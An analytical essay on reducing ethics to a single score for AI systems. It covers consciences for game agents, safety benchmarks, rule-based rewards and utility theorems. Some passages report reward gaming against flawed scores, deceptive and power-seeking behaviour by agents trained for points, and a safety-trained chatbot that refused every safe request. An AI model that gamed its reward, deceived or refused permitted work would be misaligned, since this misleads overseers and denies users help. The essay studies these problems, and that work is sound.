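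*Take Goodhart Seriously* describes a mathematical version of this condition. If extremely good answers are more common than extremely large scoring errors, a very high score usually indicates a very good answer, and optimisation stays useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. A developer would have to know about the rarest errors to tell which case applies, and ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal many of them.

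### A conscience for text games

An ethics score can also influence an agent's actions without being part of its reward. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) gave game-playing agents an "artificial conscience" that lowered the value of actions it classified as immoral. The language models are tiny by today's standards, but the experiment is still a clear test of how such a score can work.

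The researchers used 25 text adventures from the 1980s, in which players type commands and earn points for progress. The games often reward bad behaviour, and in walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral. Students spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of source code, marking morally significant actions and rating their severity from 1 to 3. Murder gets a 3, theft a 2 and attempted theft a 1. An action counts as immoral if it has a bad aspect, even if something else might justify it. In the main experiment, they used these labels only to grade the agents.

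For each situation c, a language model proposes actions, and the agent estimates the future reward, Q, that each action a will lead to. A classifier then reads a short sentence such as "I steal the key." and produces an immorality score, f. Hendrycks and colleagues had trained it on ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios with human judgements. The agent uses an adjusted value:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ·1[f(a) > τ]

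The term in brackets is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The penalty, γ, is 10. If stealing a key is worth 6 and asking for it is worth 2, a flagged theft drops to −4 and the agent asks. With a penalty of 3, the theft would still be worth 3, and the agent would steal. A penalty of 10 was large enough in these games to work as a ban.

Hendrycks and colleagues ran each agent from five starting points in every game. "Immorality" below means the total severity of an agent's harmful actions towards others in one episode.

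| Player | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without a conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, yes-or-no penalty | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Classifier, graded penalty | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Correct labels instead of the classifier | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The classifier reduced immorality by 39 per cent with almost no loss of progress in the games. The paper's text gives 64 per cent, probably because someone divided the difference between the two immorality figures by the smaller one. It also reports improvement in 23 games, but the results table shows 22.

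The graded penalty subtracts γ times f, so it uses more of the information in the ethics score than the cruder filter does. It did worse on both measures because the classifier's scores were noisy, and small differences between them were often meaningless. On a hard test of everyday moral questions, the classifier was right only 63.4 per cent of the time.

The claim that the conscience did not reduce performance needs a caveat, since all these agents completed less than 4 per cent of the games. The experts' walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral actions and still total 14.12, so an agent able to finish a game would probably lose far more by refusing to act immorally. The classifier also receives only the action, so it can't distinguish taking a stranger's lamp from taking one's own if the command is "take lamp" in both cases.

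A later benchmark, MACHIAVELLI (2023), has 134 text games with labels for deception, killing, power-seeking and other behaviour. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used ten of these games to compare a conscience applied during training with one added afterwards. The version added afterwards mixes the action probabilities of an agent trained only for points with those from a classifier, with a weight α on the classifier.

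| Agent | Points (% of maximum) | Ethical violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 |
| Conscience added afterwards, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Conscience added afterwards, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |

Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that their method produces fewer violations than the conscience applied during training. But the table shows that the agent loses nearly half its points at α = 0.5 and earns no more than random play at α = 1. Their method needs no retraining, however, and it can target one kind of wrongdoing. At α = 1 it cut killing to 50 per cent of the random level, while the conscience applied during training left it at 102 per cent.

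Reversing one sign makes the same method increase violations, much as changing one line of code made Vanderelst and Winfield's helpful robot hostile. Mujtaba and colleagues also found that when killing and physical harm decreased, deception and spying tended to increase, and vice versa, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games. A single count of violations would not show this trade-off.

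### Knowing what is wrong and acting on it

The games' first conscience depended on a model's ability to predict human moral judgements. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that this ability mostly tracks general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models one capability score, combining its results on tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge, and then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability.

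| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

A higher score always means a safer model, so the negative correlations mean that more capable models tended to behave worse. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5 per cent between the mathematics sections of two American college entrance tests, the SAT and the ACT. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, report a better ETHICS score and present the improvement as moral progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

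These correlations describe models released by 2024, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and may not hold for 2026 models. The ETHICS correlation would shrink if most new models scored near the maximum, because the benchmark could then no longer rank them. The other two depend on how developers train their models to behave, so they could have risen or fallen. The distinction between knowledge and behaviour doesn't depend on the exact figures, because a model can identify flattery in a test question and still flatter the user.

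### Searching for an ethical layer

A model that recognises moral considerations must represent them somehow, possibly in one identifiable place. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, looked for signs of such a place in a small model from Meta. They gave it 54 moral prompts and recorded which of its neurons (individual computing units) responded most strongly. Software from the research group Transluce supplied a machine-written description of what each neuron responds to. They labelled a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word such as "moral", "harm" or "fairness", except for 88 neurons that they excluded by hand.

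On average, between 5.1 and 5.7 per cent of the listed neurons were labelled ethics-related in each of four groups of prompts. Their rank varied more. In 31 versions of the trolley problem, the highest-ranked ethics-related neuron was typically third, compared with ninth in other dilemmas, policy questions and role-play. Prominent neurons were often related to the setting, such as railways or medicine, rather than to ethics. When the model was asked to rank moral values, the first ethics-related neuron came 78th, although the prompt was full of moral vocabulary.

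The 5 per cent figure doesn't show how much of the model's reasoning is ethical. Dasdan and colleagues ran no non-moral prompts for comparison, so a question about cooking might produce the same share. A neuron that responds to medical terms may also carry the information that matters in a medical dilemma. They collected only one response per prompt for this analysis, and changing the label of a single neuron alters the ranking results. Most importantly, they didn't switch any neurons off or change their activity, so they can't tell which ones affected the model's verdicts.

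Dasdan and colleagues summarise work by other researchers who have intervened in this way. Yu and colleagues (2026) found patterns of activity associated with moral foundations (broad concerns such as care and fairness) and changed models' outputs by strengthening or weakening those patterns. Liga and Yu (2025) tested individual neurons in a related Llama model, using neutral prompts as a control. Moral information inside a model can therefore influence what it writes.

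That does not establish a single ethics score. Researchers would need to find a quantity that tracks the model's moral verdicts across many kinds of situation. Altering it would have to change those verdicts but not the model's other answers. Separate patterns for care and fairness could each influence an answer without the network adding them into a total. Nobody has shown that a chatbot has a separate part for ethics, like the ethical layer in Vanderelst and Winfield's robot.

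The trolley answers also don't show whether the model has a single ethics score. Every version of the problem set one life against five, and the model recommended intervening in 19, recommended against it in one and gave no definite recommendation in 11. Some versions changed details that may matter morally, so the model could have given these mixed answers with a single score that responds to those details or with no score at all.

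### Asking a model for a number

A language model can write an ethics score when asked, whether or not it uses one internally. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* describes a 2026 debate system in which a judge model rates each side of an exchange from 0 to 1 on logic and on ethics. The user chooses weights for logic and ethics that add up to 1, and a side wins if its weighted score leads by at least a set margin.

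Suppose a challenger gets 0.8 for logic and 0.3 for ethics, the defender gets 0.5 and 0.7, and winning requires a margin of 0.1. If only logic counts, the challenger wins by 0.3. If both count equally, the scores are 0.55 and 0.60, and the exchange stays unresolved because the gap is only 0.05. If only ethics counts, the defender wins by 0.4.

The designers, Giovannelli and Kent, tested this with ten debates per setting between an empiricist and a believer in the supernatural on whether free will exists. The empiricist did better when only logic counted and when the weights were balanced. When only ethics counted, judged by a deontological standard, the believer did better, although the arguments were similar. Giovannelli and Kent present this as evidence that the system responds to its settings as intended, and it does. But the weight on ethics changed the answer to a question on which it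 had no obvious bearing, since whether free will exists isn't an ethical question and a morally admirable argument for it is no more likely to be correct.

*BEATS* (Abhishek, Erickson and Bandopadhyay, 2025) uses three language models to judge answers to 901 questions designed to reveal bias. The models give each answer five separate ratings from 1 to 10, for ethical alignment, value alignment, harm prevention, cultural sensitivity and inclusivity. Ratings were at least 7 on all five for 69 per cent of the answers, and 3 or less on all five for 2 per cent.

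Five ratings are more informative than one if they measure different things. The judges may have barely distinguished ethical alignment from value alignment, because the statistics for variation between judges are almost identical for those two ratings (176.5 and 176.1). The judges also differed by a statistically significant amount on every rating, so an answer's score depends partly on which model marks it, though with thousands of ratings even a small difference can be significant. All three judges were among the five models tested, so each marked its own answers as well as its competitors'. Using several judges reduces the effect of any favouritism but doesn't remove it.

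### Written rules and visible weights

A language model may be more reliable when it answers a narrow question, such as whether a reply contains an apology, than when it rates ethics as a whole. OpenAI's researchers built a training method on this idea. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, start from a written policy on which requests a chatbot should refuse and how. They break it down into statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "refuses", "is judgemental" or "provides what the user asked for". A grading model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and these probabilities, along with some broader ratings built from them, enter a weighted sum:

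total reward = reward model's score + w1·φ1 + w2·φ2 + … + wN·φN

Each φ is one of these estimates and each w is its weight. Mu and colleagues fit the weights automatically, using artificial answers that their rules have already ranked. For each pair, the fitting procedure tries to make this quantity small:

max(0, 1 + reward of worse answer − reward of better answer)

The quantity is 1 plus the worse answer's score minus the better answer's score, or zero if the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose a user asks for help with a crime, and a reward model trained only on helpfulness gives 2 to a full answer and 1 to a polite refusal. The refusal is the better answer, so the quantity is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. If the weights add 1.5 for refusing and subtract 2 for providing what the user asked for, and the grader is certain about both, the full answer scores 0 and the refusal scores 2.5. The refusal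 now leads by more than 1, so the quantity is zero.

Anyone with access to these weights can read them, unlike the trade-offs inside a reward model. But they aren't a list of moral priorities, because the fitting procedure sets them to correct a particular reward model. A large weight may only mean that the reward model was badly wrong on that point.

Human evaluators who didn't know which model had written which answer compared three versions:

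| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here combines the two percentages with equal weight, and rule-based rewards have the highest F1. But compared with human safety ratings, they score 2.7 points lower on safety and 12.3 points higher on helpfulness. A developer who thinks a point of safety is worth more than about 4.5 points of helpfulness should prefer the human ratings.

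Mu and colleagues also describe how a hidden trade-off can go wrong. Their first model trained with human safety ratings got a perfect score for safety but refused every safe request in the evaluation, which the raters hadn't intended. The data contained too few examples in which a refusal of a safe request ranked low, so the reward model didn't learn to penalize such refusals.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI also starts from written principles, but more general ones, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Anthropic and Google use an AI's preferences to train a reward model, while OpenAI's method adds the rule scores directly to the reward. Mu and colleagues object that general principles leave the AI a lot of discretion over what counts as harmful. That discretion is useful when a request raises a problem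 no rule covers, but it makes the trade-offs harder to check. In both methods, the principles influence the chatbot through a single number during this stage of training.

The same is true of a more recent method from researchers at Zhejiang University, Ant Group's consumer finance company and Alibaba. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that one coarse safety score encourages models to exploit its flaws. They replace it with four scores: whether the model's reasoning assesses the safety of a request, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two are consistent, and whether the answer offers something useful. They then add the four together, using three adjustable weights. Separate scores make it easier to see what went wrong, but a high score on one can still make up for a low score on another.

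Sun and colleagues' method also prioritizes general reasoning over safety when the two conflict during training, and this priority doesn't appear in that sum. They train for both at the same time, and when a change that improves one would damage the other, they remove the part of the safety adjustment that would reduce reasoning performance and leave the reasoning adjustment as it is. They aim to make models safer without making them less capable. The priority stays the same whatever weights the designers choose for the four safety ratings.

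## Why reduce moral judgement to one number?

Even designers who start with several separate ratings, as in *SAVeR²*, tend to end up with a single number, and they have some good arguments for it. But defenders of ethics scores often conflate three claims. The first is that a score can guide choice, so that a system picking the highest-scoring option will act acceptably. The second is that a score can represent a moral view, ranking options as someone with that view would. The third and strongest is that a score can determine what is right. A bank's score might guide lending well without matching anyone's moral view, or it might match the manager's view perfectly when the manager is wrong.

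### Every choice implies a price

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Suppose its designers refuse to say how much risk a saved minute is worth. The taxi still has to pick a route. If it takes one that saves five minutes but adds a one-in-a-million chance of a serious crash, its choice implies that saving five minutes is worth at least that much risk. If it rejects another route that saves five minutes but adds a ten-in-a-million chance, the most risk it will accept to save five minutes is between one and ten in a million.

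Now suppose the taxi also turns down a five-minute saving that adds a risk of only one in two million. No single exchange rate between time and risk fits all three choices, and the inconsistency is harmful because the taxi could have saved the same time at half the risk by taking this route instead of the first. This is a strong argument for writing the rate down, because a taxi that applied one rate throughout would not expose people to danger for nothing.

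The argument has limits, though. The amount of extra risk worth accepting to save a minute may vary, for instance when the passenger is in labour, and the score then has to take that into account. A system can also be consistent without trading risk for time. A taxi that always takes the safest route, and considers time only to break ties, would never accept extra risk, however much time it saved. And a consistent system can still behave badly, since a taxi could apply a monstrous trade-off every time.

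### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave this idea of consistency an exact form. Their theorem is about preferences between prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two prospects, you prefer one of them or you are indifferent.
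- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble between A and C is at least as good as a gamble between B and C at the same odds, and the reverse also holds.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If your preferences obey these axioms, a utility function can represent them. It gives each outcome a number, and you always prefer the prospect with the higher expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. Conversely, anyone who ranks prospects by expected utility obeys the axioms.

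Suppose a bank's ethics committee thinks the best outcome is a full loan that the borrower repays, and the worst is a full loan that ruins the borrower. A smaller, safe loan falls in between. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. If the committee thinks the smaller loan is exactly as good as a full loan with an 80 per cent chance of repayment, the smaller loan has a utility of 0.8. An applicant who is 90 per cent likely to repay should then get the full loan, because 0.9 is more than 0.8.

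A more cautious committee might set the break-even point at 95 per cent, and it would then give the same applicant the smaller loan. Both committees obey the axioms, and the theorem doesn't determine which is right. A committee that preferred to see borrowers ruined could obey the axioms too, and the theorem would also give it a utility function.

The theorem starts with preferences and derives numbers that describe them, whereas Aijaz and colleagues start with ratings and weights and derive decisions from them. The theorem doesn't show that those decisions match anybody's considered preferences. It also doesn't show that utility is a weighted sum of values such as fairness and harm, since utility could just as well be their product. The utility scale, like a reward model's, has no natural zero, so the theorem can't justify Aijaz and colleagues' use of zero as the border between right and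 wrong.

The theorem shows that one number can represent a moral view that obeys the axioms, but not that moral views ought to obey them. Bowling and colleagues point out that being indifferent between two things differs from having no preference, and they mention justice and mercy as virtues that some philosophers consider incomparable. The completeness axiom rules out that position by assuming that any two options can be compared.

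### Ann, Bob and Harsanyi's theorem

By the 1950s, many economists had given up on adding people's utilities together. Abram Bergson had proposed a more general "social welfare function", whose form each person could choose according to their own values. The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that the choice of form was much less free than this. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the premises of his aggregation theorem:

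1. The ranking of prospects as better or worse overall obeys the axioms of expected utility.
2. So does the ranking of prospects as better or worse for each person.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Philosophers call this the ex ante Pareto principle.

The conclusion is that the overall ranking must follow a sum of individual utilities, once each person's utility is on a suitable scale.

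*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. Suppose an apple has a utility of 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry 0.8 for Bob. On the moral scale, giving both of them bananas counts as 1 and giving both coconuts counts as 0. Suppose that giving one a banana and the other a coconut counts as 0.5, whoever gets the banana. How good is it to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry?

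Compare two ways of using a coin toss:

| Coin | Prospect 1 | Prospect 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut |
| Tails | Both get coconuts | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The prospects are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall.

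The outcomes in prospect 2 are easier to value. For Ann, an apple is as good as a 60 per cent chance of a banana, and Bob gets a coconut regardless, so the heads outcome is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. By the same reasoning, the tails outcome is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Prospect 2 is therefore worth 0.35, the average of the two. Prospect 1 must also be worth 0.35, and because its tails outcome is worth nothing, its heads outcome must be worth 0.7. This is the sum of Ann's 0.6 and Bob's 0.8, each weighted by 0.5.

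This result is more impressive than the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem because nobody assumed that moral value adds up across people. It also has moral content, which comes from its premises. In prospect 1, Ann and Bob do well or badly together, while in prospect 2 one of them always loses out. Someone who cares about equality may well think prospect 1 is better, but the Pareto principle rules this out.

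The independence axiom is also open to dispute, and the economist Peter Diamond questioned its use in social choices in 1967. Suppose giving the only banana to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob. The axiom implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ann, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

Even someone who accepts every premise still has to find the weights. If a banana for Ann alone counted as 0.9 and a banana for Bob alone as 0.1, the apple and strawberry would be worth 0.62, and the theorem would still hold. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's argument leads at most to weighted utilitarianism, in which some people may count for more than others.

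The theorem is also about adding across people rather than across moral values, so it offers some support for a program like Jeremy, which sums pleasure and displeasure over everyone affected, but none for adding a fairness rating to a harm rating.

### Is the sum really utilitarian?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to maximise total well-being, but Harsanyi's utilities represent how prospects compare when there is risk, which may differ from well-being.

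Suppose a banana gives Ann 100 units of happiness, an apple 36 and a coconut none. She still regards the apple as equal to a 60 per cent chance of a banana, although that gamble offers 60 units on average. Her utility is then proportional to the square root of her happiness. If Bob is equally cautious, the two sums can disagree:

| Outcome | Total happiness | Sum of utilities (square roots) |
|---|---|---|
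| Ann has 100, Bob has 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Each has 36 | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

A classical utilitarian prefers the first outcome, but the sum in Harsanyi's theorem favours the second. The prioritarian in the example of the nine extra years of life also added up square roots. The theorem could therefore support a rival of utilitarianism, depending on how utility relates to happiness.

Weymark added that the straight sum is partly a matter of notation. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, explain that one could replace everyone's utilities with, say, their cubes. The new numbers would rank outcomes in the same order, but the social ranking would no longer be a plain sum of them.

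Harsanyi thought this was a quibble about words. He replied that if we always choose the policy with the highest sum of these utilities, we are utilitarians, and refusing to call the utilities welfare only disguises that fact. Greaves defends him more carefully, arguing that before decision theory, words like "well-being" didn't pick out one exact scale. People could tell that one life was going better than another, but there may have been no definite answer to whether the gap was exactly twice some other gap. On this account, Harsanyi didn't confuse his utilities with another exact quantity, because none had been specified.

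Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi without relying on what words mean. They imagine an observer who ranks outcomes that are certain by total well-being, as Bentham would, and they assume that this ranking can extend to risky prospects and still meet Harsanyi's conditions. They then prove that the well-being numbers must be utilities of Harsanyi's kind, and that anyone else who meets the conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the same numbers. The proof answers Sen's objection if the assumption is true, but it is false in the example with square roots, because no ranking that follows total happiness can also respect Ann's and Bob's attitudes to risk in the way the conditions require.

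Neither side has clearly won. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark granted that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse had noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he found their solution unsatisfactory.

For a designer, the answer depends on where the numbers come from. If they come from people's choices between gambles, the designer can use Greaves's defence. Jeremy's user instead rates pleasure directly, and the program multiplies the rating by a likelihood. This treats a 50 per cent chance of a 2 as exactly as good as a certain 1. Nothing in the user's ratings guarantees that, so Sen's objection applies to Jeremy in full.

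### Is reward enough?

One argument for using a single number comes from reinforcement learning. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. If the hypothesis is correct, it applies to moral goals too.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a reward. This is a different claim, and they warn readers not to confuse the two. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to find them again and some social skill to stop other squirrels from stealing them. They add that a single reward can include a weighted combination of objectives.

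This argument is about ability and gives little support to ethics scores. Silver and colleagues suggest that many different rewards, even one for collecting round pebbles, would lead to similar abilities. If so, a system's intelligence is no evidence that its reward was good.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that agents should receive a separate reward for each objective, partly because a weighted sum can never select certain sensible compromises. Suppose one policy scores 1 for safety and 0 for speed, another scores 0 for safety and 1 for speed, and a third scores 0.4 on both. If the weights add to 1, the compromise gets 0.4 and at least one of the extremes gets 0.5 or more. But multiplying the two scores would give the compromise 0.16 and both extremes 0, so this argument counts against weighted sums rather than single numbers.

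Vamplew and colleagues also say that no single number can represent a strict order of priority, as in the taxi example, where time is used only to break ties. This is true in general, but it matters less when the possible gains are limited, as with the fixed penalty in the text games.

Their point about changing priorities is harder to answer. A taxi trained only on a combined reward has no record of how much of it came from safety, so it has to learn again if the city decides that safety should count for more. A taxi that has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost at once. It still needs a way to choose between trade-offs, and Vamplew and colleagues suggest a utility function. The two camps therefore disagree more about when to combine the values than about whether to combine them.

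### When one reward can express a goal

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what a goal must be like for the reward hypothesis to hold. It must obey the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and one more, which concerns time. With only the first four, a suitable number exists, but calculating it may require the system's entire history. Ordinary rewards depend only on the latest step, and for those the fifth axiom is necessary:

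value of (event, then future) = reward for the event + γ × value of the future

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the event. An early event can therefore shrink the difference between two possible futures, but it can't reverse their ranking.

Promises break this rule. Suppose a delivery robot has one dose of medicine, and Ann needs it slightly more than Bob. Normally the robot should give it to Ann, but if it has promised the dose to Bob, perhaps it should go to him. The promise reverses the ranking of the two futures, and no γ between 0 and 1 can do that. A designer can fix this by recording the promise as part of the current situation, so that the reward can depend on it. But the designer has to know in advance which parts of the past matter morally, and for duties, debts and apologies the list could be long.

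Limits can also break the axioms. Suppose a taxi must save as much time as possible while keeping its average risk at or below 10 units:

| Option | Minutes saved | Risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 20 | 15 | No |
| C | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Coin toss between A and C | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Coin toss between B and C | 10 | 7.5 | Yes |

The taxi prefers A to B because B is over the limit. Yet it prefers a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C, because both gambles are within the limit and the one with B saves more time. This violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that such goals can also violate continuity. The limit may not be the mistake, since a risk limit worked well in the Munich car planner.

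*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that writing down a reward function of this kind forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and so excludes incommensurability, the lack of a common scale for two values. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes several goals that such rewards can't express, and asks whether those goals are unreasonable or the axioms too strict. The goal seems reasonable at least in the case of the promise.

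### A number that people can check

The most practical argument for a score is that people can inspect an explicit number, compare it with others, audit the calculation and object to the result. This is much harder to do with a loan officer's hunch or the inside of a large neural network.

*Decisional value scores* (Waters, Mapp and Honenberger, 2024) proposes a family of scores. An evaluator picks a standard, such as fairness or transparency, and rates how well each decision meets it. The evaluator can then report the score for one decision, the total, the average, or the share of decisions that pass. These measures can rank systems differently. A system with 950 acceptable decisions out of 1,000 has a better ratio than one with 90 out of 100, but it has also made 50 bad decisions instead of 10.

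Waters and colleagues want to compare people, programs and combinations of the two, for example in decisions about bail. They warn that the comparisons are unlikely to mean much unless the evaluator counts decisions in the same way for each. This is difficult because a neural network's output could count as one decision, or each internal unit's activation could count as a decision too.

Their scores for language models show how public arithmetic helps. To measure how accessible a model is to outsiders, they rate its training data, the model itself and its training procedure from 0 to 1, and multiply the three ratings. The last two columns below apply their formula and a simple average to the ratings they published for three models then in wide use:

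| Model | Data | Model | Training | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Command-R | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| Llama 2 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.506 | 0.8 |

Waters and colleagues multiply their ratings to get accessibility scores of 0.506 for Llama 2 and 0.001 for Claude 3, a ratio of about 500. Averaging the same ratings gives a ratio of 8. The order stays the same, but most of the gap comes from the decision to multiply. Readers can check this quickly because the paper gives the ratings and the formula, but they couldn't work it out from the two scores alone.

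The argument therefore supports being explicit more than it supports having a single number. People can also inspect written rules, or separate ratings that haven't been combined. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent with one reward can give little explanation for an action beyond its having the highest expected reward, while an agent with several can show which objective it gave up and what a different trade-off would have led to. A bank that wants applicants to be able to challenge its decisions should publish the parts of its score along with the total.

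Waters and colleagues concede that people may never agree on what concepts such as fairness mean, and that many ethics metrics are only proxies for richer values that are harder to measure. They warn that treating a proxy as the value itself can create new ethical problems. They also think a metric can be worth using partly because it is easy to apply or acceptable to the public, even if it isn't the most accurate. That is a reasonable defence of using a score as a guide, but anyone who accepts it can no longer claim that the score settles what is right.

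They also leave rights violations and failures to meet a minimum standard of fairness out of the sum. They mark such decisions with the empty-set symbol instead of a low number, so that ordinary benefits elsewhere can't make up for them.

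## Can one fixed weighting represent values that conflict?

Most moral conflicts are less clear-cut than the rights violations that Waters and colleagues exclude from the sum. A promise may matter more than a small benefit but less than a large one, and two good options may be too different to rank. Several objections to ethics scores start from such conflicts. Some apply only to weighted sums, while others would apply to any single number.

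### Duties without a fixed ranking

The British philosopher W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that morality has several basic duties. Skelton (2024), in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, counts five:

- fidelity, or keeping promises and not lying
- reparation for wrongs one has done
- gratitude for benefits one has accepted
- beneficence, or doing as much good as possible
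- non-maleficence, or not harming others

Ross called these prima facie duties. Each one always counts for or against an act, but another duty can override it. In Skelton's example, someone has promised to attend a faculty meeting but could help accident victims instead. Beneficence outweighs fidelity here, so they should help. The broken promise still matters, because they now owe something to the person they let down. A score that only identifies the better option leaves out that obligation.

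Ross thought that some duties are normally stricter than others, but he gave no fixed ranking. For example, he thought it wrong to harm one person to prevent harm to two, though preventing a large enough harm could justify it. He thought we can be certain that we have these duties, but that our judgement about which one takes priority in a particular case is always fallible.

Ross held that the right act has the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, which sounds like a sum. A fixed weighting can also reproduce his remark about harm. If causing a harm counts ten times as much as preventing one, it is wrong to harm one person to protect two but right to do so to protect eleven. But a fixed weighting conflicts with Ross's view because he claimed that the weights depend on the situation.

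### What MedEthEx learned

Anderson and colleagues, who also built Jeremy, designed the program MedEthEx in 2006 to advise health workers. It deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a rating, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction, on each of three prima facie duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good.

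In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of an irrational fear of medicine. The drug would almost certainly cure an infection that will otherwise probably kill him.

| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal | Lead for trying again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Avoiding harm | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Doing good | +2 | −2 | +4 |

The health worker should try again, because the fear makes the refusal less than fully autonomous. If the patient refused because of long-held religious beliefs, the decision would be fully autonomous, and accepting it would rate +2 on autonomy. The health worker should then accept it, even though the patient would probably die.

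The designers supplied the right answers for four cases, and the program searched for a principle that fitted them. It found one that also covered the other 14 possible cases. Under this principle, the health worker should try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a serious violation of the duty to do good.

No weighted sum of these ratings can match that principle. Suppose a mild threat of harm gives trying again a lead of 2, half the lead in the table. Call the weights wa for autonomy, wh for avoiding harm and wg for doing good. Two of the cases then make incompatible demands:

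- If the refusal isn't fully autonomous and the only other concern is a mild harm, trying again must win. This requires 2wh > 2wa, so wh must be greater than wa.
- If the refusal is fully autonomous and the patient will probably die, accepting it must win. This requires 3wa > 4wh + 4wg, so wh must be less than three quarters of wa.

A designer could make the weighted sum work by changing the ratings. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal were rated +10 instead of +2, weights of 1 on autonomy, 1.1 on avoiding harm and 0.6 on doing good would give the right answer in all 18 cases. The problem is therefore more the rating scale, which puts full autonomy only one point above partial autonomy, than the adding.

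The designers' answers are also open to dispute. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a machine may eventually have just one duty, to achieve a good enough level of expected welfare. On this view, Anderson and colleagues simply assume the exceptions that a one-duty theory supposedly can't handle. This complaint is fair, because a program trained on a strict utilitarian's answers would have learned a different principle. MedEthEx shows that a fixed weighting can fail to express one plausible view of medical ethics, but not that the view is correct.

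### Options that resist ranking

A student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses this case to explain the small-improvement argument. If neither option seems better to the student, their scores would have to be equal, say 70 each. Now suppose he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought, so that joining scores 71. If the two options had been equal, this would settle the matter. Yet he would probably feel as torn as before, which suggests that the options were never equal.

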